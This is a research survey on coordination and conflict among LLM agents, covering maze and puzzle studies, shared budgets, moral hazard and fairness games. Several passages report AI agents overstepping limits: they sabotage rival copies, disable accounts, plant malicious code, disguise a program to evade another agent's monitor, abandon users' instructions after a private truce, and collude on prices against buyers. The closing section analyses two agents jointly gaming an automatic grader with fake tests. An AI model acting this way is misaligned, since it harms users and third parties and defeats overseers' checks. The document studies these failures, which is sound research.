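In the terms of the earlier sections, the second group mainly covers miscoordination. The "misalignment" in its name mostly refers to what agents tell one another and how they use that information, whereas in AI safety a misaligned agent is usually one whose goals differ from those its principal intended. An agent gains nothing by failing to ask for clarification, and even "withholding information" requires no motive. One type of failure, acting against one's own reasoning, does not involve a partner at all.

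*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes "conflicting objectives" in the group, although none of the taxonomy's fourteen types describes them. A framework could create such a conflict by accident, for instance by telling one agent to finish quickly and another to keep finding faults. The taxonomy has categories only for the symptoms of that conflict.

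*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy of failures, built from multi-round conversations that ended in a wrong answer. It allows several labels per failure because the causes often interact. But we can't tell from failures alone whether teamwork caused them, because the same lapses may also occur in conversations that succeed, and a single agent might have failed at the same problem. Measuring what teamwork adds or takes away requires giving the same problem to a single agent and to a team.

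### Half a maze each

Davidson and colleagues made this comparison with mazes on a 6×6 grid. Two agents each get a map of the same maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show every square. The agents discuss the route in ordinary language and move only when both agree. Stepping into a wall ends the game. The researchers also gave the mazes to one agent alone, first with the whole map and then with both half-maps. The second condition shows how much of any drop in performance comes just from combining two maps.

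Of the 32 models tested, about half solved nearly every maze when working alone with the whole map. Almost all did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The score is the fraction of the route that the agents complete, so a pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. The table shows results for some of the pairs.

| Model, paired with its own copy | Average score | Mazes solved |
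|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

In theory, a pair need not do worse than a solo agent here. Pynadath and Tambe proved that when messages carry no penalty, a team can do no worse by sharing every observation, and each agent's map is only 36 symbols long. But smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 often never shared their maps, and instead explored one step at a time and asked about squares as they reached them. Agents read in the prompt that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged long messages, although the solo agents read the same line.

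Sending the map is not enough if the agents number its squares differently. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the square to the right of the start was open and the square below it was a wall:

1. Agent 1 writes positions as (row, column) and proposes moving right to (1, 2), which its map shows as open.
2. Agent 2 writes positions as (column, row). The wall on its map is in row 2, column 1, so it also calls that square (1, 2) and objects that (1, 2) is a wall.
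3. Agent 1 gives way, reasoning that a wall on either map must be real.
4. The agents choose (2, 1) instead, because Agent 1 had wrongly listed it as open. In Agent 1's numbering, this is the wall.

The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in both coordinate systems, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. Davidson and colleagues call the missing step grounding, which means making sure both sides understand a message the same way. The problem resembles agreeing on a convention, except that these agents could have settled it with one sentence.

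The first message had a large effect. When o3 opened a game with another copy of itself, it typically described its map, explained how it numbered the squares and asked for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini's opening messages were vaguer. A mixed pair averaged 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 tended to imitate its partner's looser style.

To isolate this effect, the researchers let o3 write only the opening message and then replaced it with the weaker model. Because o3 had seen only half the map by then, it could not provide a solution, but its message still substantially improved the weaker pair's score. Bringing o3 in after two weaker models had been talking for several turns helped less.

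### Four places where information gets lost

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the maze study's method beyond mazes, which might be unusually easy to misdescribe, to 32 tasks in three families. Spatial tasks mostly involve finding routes. Relational tasks involve questions about networks, such as who is whose ancestor in a family tree. Constraint tasks include planning seating and scheduling meetings across time zones. As in the maze study, each agent sees part of the problem, and neither part is enough to solve it alone.

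The tax is the score of one agent with the whole problem minus the score of two copies with a part each:

tax = *s*(solo) − *s*(pair).

Across 11 models, with 50 attempts per model on each task, pairs lost an average of 28% of the solo score. The average loss was 44% on spatial tasks, 24% on relational tasks and 15% on constraint tasks, and every model lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint tasks. The next table gives the average scores, including those of a single agent that received both partial views.

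| Task family | One agent, whole problem | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent could combine the two partial views with little loss. On spatial tasks, having to combine them lowered its score by 0.049, and splitting the views between two agents lowered the score by another 0.273. In all three task families, dividing the problem between agents accounted for at least 80% of the total loss.

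Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four stages of a conversation:

1. **Grounding.** An agent states something that neither view supports. In a street-map task, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with their rows and columns swapped. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls.
2. **Querying.** Neither agent asks for what it lacks. In a logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues without asking a single specific question, and got one of 12 entries right.
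3. **Integration.** Nobody writes down the combined picture. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move of a maze, and then one of them declared the game finished.
4. **Re-derivation.** The partner does not recompute the answer. In another DeepSeek game, an agent wrote out a combined map with a wall at one square, then called the same square open in its proposed route. It ended the game in that message, so its partner had no chance to catch the contradiction.

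A language model judged each conversation at each stage. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with the majority view of four human experts. About two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages, so it is hard to tell which lapse caused the failure. Another 13% of failed conversations passed all four stages.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that these lapses matter. The researchers added four rules to the prompt: give a source for every claim, ask at least one specific question, state the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before accepting it. The rules recovered about 38% of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 52%. Without the recomputation rule, the other three recovered only about 10%. Conversations took fewer turns but contained about 43% more characters.

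The models therefore had some ability they did not use until told to. A developer could write such rules into the team's instructions, much as Boutilier's designer supplies a convention. It is less clear how much this would help in ordinary work, since the study used only two agents and generated puzzles with exact answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that in programming, a grounding failure would occur when an agent makes a claim about a function that does not exist, and a re-derivation failure when a reviewer approves a change because its description sounds confident. They leave open which stage would cause the most trouble in programming.

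### When every agent is right by its own view

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) studies failures that no agent could find by checking its own work, unlike the agents' mistake in the DeepSeek game, which a careful reader could find in a single message.

Suppose two agents share a budget of ten test runs and have used none. Each keeps its own account and wants to make six runs:

1. Agent 1 checks that 6 is no more than 10, and starts.
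2. Agent 2, working at the same time, makes the same check and starts.
3. The team makes 12 runs and exceeds the budget by two.

Two agents can exceed a shared budget even when each agent's action is valid given the state it saw and either agent alone would have stayed within the limit. A shared reward that falls to zero if the team overspends may not prevent this, because the budget limits the sum of the two accounts and neither account contains that sum.

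Heng describes two fixes. A single ledger can check each request against the running total before approving it. It would approve the first six runs and refuse the second request because only four runs would remain. Alternatively, the designer can give each agent a quota of five, which keeps the team within its limit but prevents one agent from using runs the other leaves unused. In the terms of the earlier sections, the quota is a convention fixed in advance, and the ledger is a central controller for the running total alone.

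In one experiment, a team of three language-model agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) had a task with a limit of 20 command runs. With no help, they exceeded the limit in all five attempts, reaching about three times the allowed number. When they were shown the live total, they still exceeded it in four of five attempts. When the software around the models refused the 21st command, no attempt went over.

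That last result follows from the design, since the agents could no longer overspend. Average progress on the task did not fall when the limit took effect, and agents that could see the total mostly ignored the limit, so missing information does not explain their behavior. These two results are more informative, but five attempts per version are too few to estimate how often either result would occur.

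Agents can also reach pairwise agreements that cannot all be met together. Suppose three agents maintain connected programs. Agents 1 and 2 must use the same data format, and so must Agents 2 and 3, but Agents 1 and 3 must use different ones. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three, because the first two force Agents 1 and 3 to use the same format. If each pair checks only whether its own requirement can be met, every check will pass despite the conflict.

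A theorem from database research shows that pairwise checks for contradictions suffice if the connections between agents form a tree, as in a chain from planner to coder to tester, but may not if they form a loop. In one of Heng's studies, agents with separate views combined sets of categories from different sources and left hidden contradictions in 9 of 40 cases. A pairwise check caught none of these, while a check of the whole network caught all nine, but removing the contradictions reduced the quality of some repairs.

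### Facts that no agent can see

Heng also gives an exact condition for when an agent can guarantee success despite missing information. The agent can always choose a valid action if and only if a single action is valid in every situation that would produce what it observes. Robot 2 does not meet this condition in the barrier problem, because no action is valid in both situations that look the same to its camera.

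If *k* situations look identical to an agent and each needs a different action, no policy, even a randomized one, can succeed with probability above 1/*k* in all of them. The same limit applies to a team if none of its members can tell the situations apart, even if they exchange messages, because agents can only share what at least one of them has observed.

In Heng's test, a language model had to work out the current value of a shared setting that several teams had changed and restored. It solved all 40 tasks when it could see the latest event. When that event was hidden, three histories looked the same, so guessing would solve about 13 tasks. The model solved between 12 and 17, whether it reasoned for longer, worked with reviewers or took a majority vote. Adding one sentence that stated the hidden event brought the score back to 40.

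The experiment's design nearly guaranteed this result, because the researcher had removed the only fact that could settle the answer. The result is still useful for diagnosing a team's failure, because a developer can check whether any agent had the decisive fact. If one did, better communication might help. Otherwise, the team needs another source of information, which a fourth reviewer won't provide.

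### Does a team do better than one agent?

The two studies of paired agents measured a loss, but companies use teams because they expect a gain. *The Collaboration Tax* proves that a pair cannot beat a single agent that has all the information and makes the best possible use of it, since the lone agent could reproduce any answer the pair would give. A team can therefore win only when the lone agent falls short of the best policy or cannot have everything the team has.

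Sun and colleagues found two cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which pairs beat the same model working alone on constraint tasks. The comparison did not control for computation, because the lone agent wrote one answer and reviewed it once, while the pair could exchange messages up to 50 times. The review had not helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone on these tasks, which suggests that extra computation may not explain the pairs' advantage. This is only weak evidence, since one review adds much less computation than a long conversation.

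The difference in computation can be large because each agent rereads the conversation before replying. If a conversation has *T* messages of *K* tokens each, the agents read a total of

*K* × *T* × (*T* − 1) / 2

tokens of earlier messages. With 20 messages of 100 tokens, they write 2,000 tokens and read 19,000, not counting the instructions. A comparison at equal compute would let the lone agent spend a similar amount, perhaps on several independent attempts from which it picks the best.

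Teams often lose their advantage over single agents when conditions are closer to equal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. Cemri and colleagues note that teams' gains over single agents on popular benchmarks are often minimal.

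These results do not rule out an advantage for teams on some kinds of work. The mazes and puzzles fit easily into one model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, but a large code base may not. Agents may also have different access rights, as when two companies' agents plan a delivery together and neither company will share its files with the other. In that case, a single agent with all the information can serve only as a benchmark. Agents working in parallel may also finish sooner, but none of these scores account for speed.

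A company might pair an expensive model with a cheap one. On Sun and colleagues' tasks, two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932 and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352. A pair with one of each scored 0.756 when GPT-4.1 nano spoke first and 0.706 when GPT-5 did. Both mixed scores are above 0.642, the midpoint of the same-model scores, so the stronger model made up for some of its partner's weakness. But GPT-5 alone scored 0.994, higher than any of the pairs. The mixed pair did better when the weaker model spoke first, while Davidson and colleagues found the opposite order effect with o3, so letting the stronger model start may help in mazes but not in every task.

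### Will better models fix it?

More capable models clearly did better in pairs in the maze study. The paired score rose from 0.55 for GPT-4.1 to 0.88 for o3 and 0.99 for GPT-5, and from 0.41 for Grok 3 to 0.92 for Grok 4. GPT-5's score barely fell when the mazes grew to 10×10, while the scores of the other strong models tested on larger mazes fell considerably. GPT-5's few failures on the original size were errors in the grading software, so it had essentially closed the gap on this task.

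Newer or larger models did not always score higher. GPT-5 nano scored 0.38, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini, while Grok 3 mini scored 0.90, far above the larger Grok 3. Many of the models that did badly were small ones trained to imitate a larger model. Davidson and colleagues suspect that this training loses some of the ability to collaborate. That matters because companies often use small models as the helpers in a team to save money.

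Across the wider set of tasks, the tax also fell steadily as capability rose. The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half their solo score when working in pairs, while GPT-5 lost about 6%. Several stronger models have come out since GPT-5's release in August 2025, so the loss for current models on these puzzles may be smaller. The study gives no reliable way to calculate it. Sun and colleagues could use the way a new model's agents talked to predict which tasks would cause it the most trouble, but not how large its overall loss would be.

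Stronger models also disagree about somewhat different things. In the mazes, weaker starting agents were somewhat less likely to disagree with their partners. When a disagreement occurred, a strong second agent had 61% higher odds than a medium one of disputing the plan or the way to describe the map. Such disputes may be useful, since an agent that challenges a bad move can save the game. They also suggest that capable agents can still have something to settle after they agree on the facts.

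Some problems remain however capable the agents are. Agents cannot work out by reasoning alone which 1.0 lever a stranger will pull in the lever game, or recover Heng's hidden event. It is less clear whether greater capability would solve the shared-budget problem. A more capable team that saw the live total might stop at 20, but two agents acting at the same moment could still each use the last run unless something outside them decides whose request comes first.

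## Studies of agents with different goals: what the shared-reward assumption hides

Suppose two agents each choose whether to work. An agent that works adds 0.8 to a reward that both receive, but it alone pays a cost *c*, such as the price of its computing time. It gains 0.8 − *c* from working, so it works only if *c* is below 0.8. But the other agent also gains 0.8, so the work benefits the pair whenever *c* is below 1.6.

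Between those two figures the agents face a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows their payoffs when *c* is 1.

| | Agent 2 works | Agent 2 rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 works** | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.2, 0.8 |
| **Agent 1 rests** | 0.8, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by resting, whatever the other does, so both rest and get 0 instead of the 0.6 each would get if both worked. The gap widens in larger teams. With ten agents, one agent's work is worth 8 to the team but still only 0.8 to the agent that does it.

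Both agents still receive the same reward for the same outcome, so the conflict comes entirely from the cost that each bears alone. If the owner gives both agents the total of the two payoffs, as in the conversions described earlier, each works whenever *c* is below 1.6 and the task is fully cooperative again. A company can accidentally bring back the conflict if it tells all its agents to serve one project but charges each for its own computing time or scores each on its own output.

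### Moral hazard in teams

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is the standard economic analysis of this problem. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) summarises the task as finding a way to pay team members who can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort.

The team does best when each agent adds effort until the burden of the next unit of effort equals the value of the output it adds. An agent will do this only if it receives the full value of that extra output. But if the members divide the output among themselves, they can't all receive the full value, because their shares add up to one. In the example, work produces 1.6 and the worker keeps half.

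Holmström's remedy is a principal whose pay scheme does not have to balance the budget, so the payments need not add up to the output. With *c* = 1, the principal could pay each agent 1.6 if total output reaches 3.2, and nothing otherwise. An agent whose partner works gains 0.6 by working and 0 by resting, so both working is an equilibrium. But an agent whose partner rests would lose 1 by working, so both resting is also an equilibrium. The scheme removes the reward for free riding but leaves the agents with the coordination problem of the lifting game.

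Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that such schemes do not generally lead to the best effort levels when agents dislike risk. Measuring more than the total can help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, an efficient scheme that balances the budget and limits what members can lose exists, apart from exceptional cases, exactly when

(total number of effort choices) / (*n* − 1) < number of measured outputs.

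Three agents with one effort choice each give 3/2, so two separately measured outputs are enough and one is not.

Someone training software agents can avoid the budget problem because a training reward is only a number. Ten agents can each receive the full team reward, but no firm could afford to pay each of ten workers the full value of what the team produces. The problem returns when the costs are real and are charged to different accounts.

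### Language models that pay to help

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how language models respond to such costs. Each agent must pick from several options, one of which is unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. The partner can either earn 0.35 from its own task or give that up and pay a fee *k* to check the options and post a warning.

In one version, scripted partners ensured that the team succeeded if the model checked and failed if it did not. Success was worth 1 to the team, and the model received a share α of that. Checking therefore paid the model more only if

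α > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, the model needed a share above 0.45 to gain from checking, although the team gained regardless of how the reward was divided. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra began checking close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024, respectively. Sol switched from never checking just below the threshold to always checking just above it.

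In other cases, the models did not maximize their own payoff. Opus 4.8 checked in 46.3% of the decisions where checking lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and said they prioritized keeping the other agent from making an unsafe choice.

But Fable 5 was not a dependable helper. When copies of it played both roles without scripts, it checked in 55.6% of cases with no fee and 5.6% with a fee of 0.15, and its teams never succeeded.

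The unscripted game contains a dilemma like the one at the start of this section. If both agents check, each gets 0.65 − *k*, and if neither does, each gets 0.35, so checking is better for both when *k* is below 0.30. However, an agent that skips the check gets 0.50 if its partner still warns it, and this is more than 0.65 − *k* once *k* exceeds 0.15. Sol kept helping well past that point, and still checked in 70% of cases at a fee of 0.30.

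### What returns with separate payoffs

The couple choosing between football and ballet face several problems because they prefer different evenings. They must bargain over which to choose. The football fan can falsely say the ballet has sold out. Either can commit in advance by buying a non-refundable ticket, so that the other must follow or spend the evening alone. Either can threaten to stay at home unless the other gives in, even though carrying out the threat would hurt both. And each must decide how far to trust the other's word. If their payoffs were identical, these problems would disappear, and neither would gain by lying or threatening, because the best outcome for one would also be the best for the other.

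*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that research on common interest needs to be complemented by work on mixed motives, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise. In one example, a driver will let another driver cross several lanes of busy traffic only if the second driver commits to moving on and not staying in the first driver's lane.

These studies also show why talking is less effective when interests differ. In a game like the lifting game, an agent can announce that it will take the better but riskier action. If its partner believes this and takes that action too, the speaker does best by keeping its word. In the game of Chicken, each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves. Both can announce that they are going straight, and if both find a way to commit to it, they crash.

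Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of trust in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

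A second test required more trust. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17% to 36%, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Being suspicious of everyone would help in the first test but hurt in the second. Pynadath and Tambe's theorem that a team should share everything applies only to situations like the second test, and an agent that has only worked with honest team-mates has had no practice with situations like the first.

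### When two ideas of fairness collide

Agents can fail to cooperate even if each of their designers wants a fair outcome. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several good outcomes, where different standards of fairness favour different ones.

| | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
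| **Agent 1: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A designer who wants the highest total would have both agents always play B, for a total of 5. One who wants equality would have them always play S. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the payoffs, the agents alternate between B and S and average 3 and 1.5. The product is 4.5, compared with 4 for always playing B or always playing S.

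Stastny and colleagues trained agents to follow one of these standards and to punish a partner that departed from it. The table gives average payoffs over 40 training runs.

| Pairing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both seek the highest total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both seek the highest total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
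| Both avoid inequality, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training the agents separately did almost no harm when their designers had chosen the same standard, but the agents got nothing when the designers had chosen different ones. A second learning method, which has no explicit standard, averaged 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play but only 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play.

This resembles the failures with strangers in Hanabi and the lever game, but it is harder to fix. Suppose the agents first announce which standards they would accept, and a random draw picks one that both named. If both agents accept both standards, Agent 1 averages 3 and Agent 2 averages 1.5. Agent 1 can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the highest total, and Agent 2 can raise its own to 2 by accepting only equality, but if both do this, they get 0. A stubborn partner can therefore exploit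 an agent that accepts both standards. When the agents' interests are identical, as in a game where both matching choices give each agent 1, an agent never loses by being willing to accept both.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination occurs between agents with the same goal. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and includes any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, usually because it harms a third party.

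Their definition of conflict covers far more than fighting. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and if many assistants did the same, nobody could get a table. Their example of collusion is the German petrol market, where pricing algorithms spread from 2017. Studies found that adopting these algorithms raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

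Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives lead away from the desired outcome, and more capable agents can end up further from it. If so, research on shared rewards concentrates on the one of these three failures that progress in AI is most likely to reduce anyway.

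The maze results in the previous section support the first half of this forecast, since GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone. Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence on the second half.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic based a test on a pattern it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 attempts per model, each lasting up to four hours.

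All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code that appeared to come from another agent. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would not interfere with it.

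Most attempts with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often after the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted. This is evidence against a simple version of the forecast that conflict worsens with capability. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before reaching a truce, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

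Agents that make a truce may also lack the authority to do so. In several Mythos 5 attempts, the agents held a performance contest to decide which language would win. The Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but favoured Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although nobody had asked the users whether they accepted the terms.

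All three agents ran on the same model, so they shared whatever values it had learned. Their incompatible instructions were enough to bring them into conflict.

### Sellers that stopped competing

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and was told to maximise its own profit. In such a market, called Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller. If four sellers charge 14 and share 100 buyers equally, each earns 25 × 4 = 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 takes every buyer and earns 100 × 3.99 = 399, until the others follow. Repeated undercutting should push the price down towards 10, which is good for buyers.

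With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the channel was removed, they kept colluding by using the public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

The sellers cooperated successfully by avoiding a price war that would have left them all worse off. They did so even without messages, which is what research on coordination tries to achieve. A score that counts only the sellers' rewards cannot measure the harm to buyers, because the buyers are not among the agents.

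### Copies of one model

Anthropic also studied large groups with a common task. When it had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws using a shared forum, a group running on Mythos Preview found 266. Separate agents without a forum found 21, but they used about a quarter as many tokens and had instructions to look only at core code. Within that code, the two approaches found flaws at a similar rate per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the methods complemented each other.

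Agents searching for flaws barely depend on one another. Building a program together is harder, so Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating an online fantasy game. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes to the same files, but many conflicted and few made it into the final program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still had a high acceptance rate. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

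Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name. Emmons and colleagues' identical taxis have the same problem, because nothing tells them apart. Making the same choice also makes shared resources easy to exhaust. In one run, agents competing for a limited job queue sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

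Similarity could help agents with different goals cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this by telling pairs of agents how closely their answers on a benchmark had matched, while reminding them that each was trying to maximise its own points. It reports that this information can lead to cooperation. But similarity can also hurt agents. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

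### Do methods built for teams still work?

The best way to see what the shared-reward assumption hides is to keep the task fixed and change only the reward. Pant and Yu did this in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), using 20 simulated environments based on relationships between firms that both cooperate and compete. They trained 16 learning algorithms with three kinds of reward: an agent's own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, and the payoff of the whole group.

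In an environment modelled on Apple's App Store, centralised training beat the best independent learner by 3.5% with the group reward and by 1.7% with the partly shared reward. When each agent learned only from its own payoff, the best independent learner led by 8.1%. The leading approach changed between private and partly shared rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. In nine of those, as in the App Store one, independent learning led with private rewards and centralised training led with partly shared ones.

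These differences are modest, and centralised training did not always perform best when rewards were partly shared. Independent learners outperformed it by 7.7% in environments about trust and by 11.8% in those about collective effort. Pant and Yu suggest that a central estimate becomes less useful when the agents' own actions keep changing the relationship between them. Still, a ranking from a fully cooperative benchmark is weak evidence of which method will suit agents with separate interests.

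Sharing rewards can also make training less stable. In a six-agent environment, three related algorithms broke down numerically in all 78 runs with shared or partly shared rewards, but in only 4 of 39 runs with private rewards. In a shorter test they broke down under every kind of reward, so the instability comes from the algorithms, though the kind of reward seems to affect whether a run breaks down.

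*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on household tasks, comparing tasks that have only a shared goal with tasks that also give each agent private aims. The private aims compete with the shared goal for a limited number of turns and messages but do not directly oppose it. The table shows how often four of the models achieved the shared goal on the standard tasks.

| Model | Shared goal only | Shared goal and private aims |
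|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 53.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 43.9% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.2% | 13.0% |
| o3 | 13.6% | 11.1% |

All four models did worse with private aims, but only Gemini Pro's drop was large compared with the standard errors of about four to seven points. On a harder set, every model scored below 10% both with and without private aims, with no consistent difference between the two conditions. The two conditions also use different tasks, so even Gemini Pro's drop may not come from the private aims alone. Juneja and colleagues attribute 93% of the failures they examined to problems such as withheld information, ignored limits on what a partner could do, and messages sent to the wrong agent. Agents that do not openly conflict seem to fail mostly in the same ways as teams with one goal.

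A high team score can also hide the loss of helpful behaviour. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite a model's instructions so that the team would score higher in the checking game. Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of checks fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option had always looked the most valuable, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to 0% when he reversed it.

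### Why study shared rewards at all?

Most realistic settings are mixed, as *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, but it is also common for one owner to run several agents, and that owner can often remove a conflict by changing the instructions or the reward. Hammond and colleagues observe that two people rarely have exactly the same objectives, even on the same sports team, whereas a designer can more easily give two AI agents exactly the same goal. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) has a separate chapter on agents under a single governing body, which covers failures in both agent interaction and governance.

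Studying one difficulty at a time also helps researchers identify why agents fail to agree. When two agents have different goals, the cause may be those goals, a misunderstanding or poor learning. In the climbing game, the agents share a reward, so conflicting goals cannot be the cause. In Anthropic's codebase experiment, the agents' three instructions were incompatible, and the agents also wrongly assumed that the others meant to obstruct them. Designers need to separate these two causes because better communication can correct the false assumption but cannot reconcile the instructions.

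The defence is weaker when it assumes that agents with one owner must share one goal. The economist Theodore Groves made a similar point about team theory in the 1970s, noting that employees far down a large organisation may pursue objectives quite different from its own, especially when its leaders cannot monitor what they do. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish this "vertical" problem, between a principal and its agent, from the "horizontal" one between several principals. A single owner avoids the horizontal problem but still has to solve the vertical one for every agent. The owner's instructions can also create conflict, as when two departments of one company tell their agents to write the same program in different languages. Before relying on results about shared reward, an owner can check whether any agent could better follow its own instructions, keep to its budget or raise its score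 while making the team's result worse.

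## Safety evidence: when a well-coordinated team does harm

A team with no conflict between its agents can still act against its principal. A shared reward only gives the agents the same objective. If the reward is a poor measure of what the principal wants, they all have an incentive to pursue the wrong result together.

### When better coordination makes things worse

Suppose Agent 1 writes a program and Agent 2 writes its tests. Each can do its job properly or take a shortcut. Agent 1's shortcut is a program that prints a few fixed answers, and Agent 2's is a set of tests that accepts only those answers. An automatic grader rewards the team if the program passes the tests, with a bonus for finishing early. If only one agent takes its shortcut, the program fails. Each cell shows the team's reward, then an arrow and the outcome's value to the principal, who loses 5 by shipping a program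 that doesn't work.

| | Agent 2: shortcut | Agent 2: proper work |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: shortcut** | 10 → −5 | 0 → 0 |
| **Agent 1: proper work** | 0 → 0 | 6 → 6 |

When both agents work properly, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because either would cut the shared reward from 6 to 0 by switching alone. Their reward is below the team optimum, but the principal gets 6, its best available result. If the agents switch together, their reward rises to 10 and the principal's value falls to −5.

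Many of the methods in earlier sections would help the agents make that switch. A single message could be enough. An optimistic learner would value the shortcut at 10 and proper work at 6, so it would choose the shortcut. Better credit assignment wouldn't prevent this. When both agents take the shortcut, a difference reward with proper work as the default gives each of them 10 − 0 = 10, because the team would get 0 if only one of them did proper work. This correctly measures each agent's effect on the team's reward, so it reinforces the shortcut.

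Whether ordinary learners settle on proper work depends on how often they take the shortcut at the start. If an agent's partner takes the shortcut with probability *p*, the agent's expected reward is 10*p* for the shortcut and 6(1 − *p*) for proper work, so the shortcut is better once *p* exceeds 0.375. Agents that start by choosing at random (*p* = 0.5) are already above that threshold, while agents that start with a strong habit of proper work are well below it.

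Poor coordination is an unreliable safeguard, because the same weakness would hurt the principal if the reward were right. Correcting the reward is a better remedy, but the principal must first notice the shortcut.

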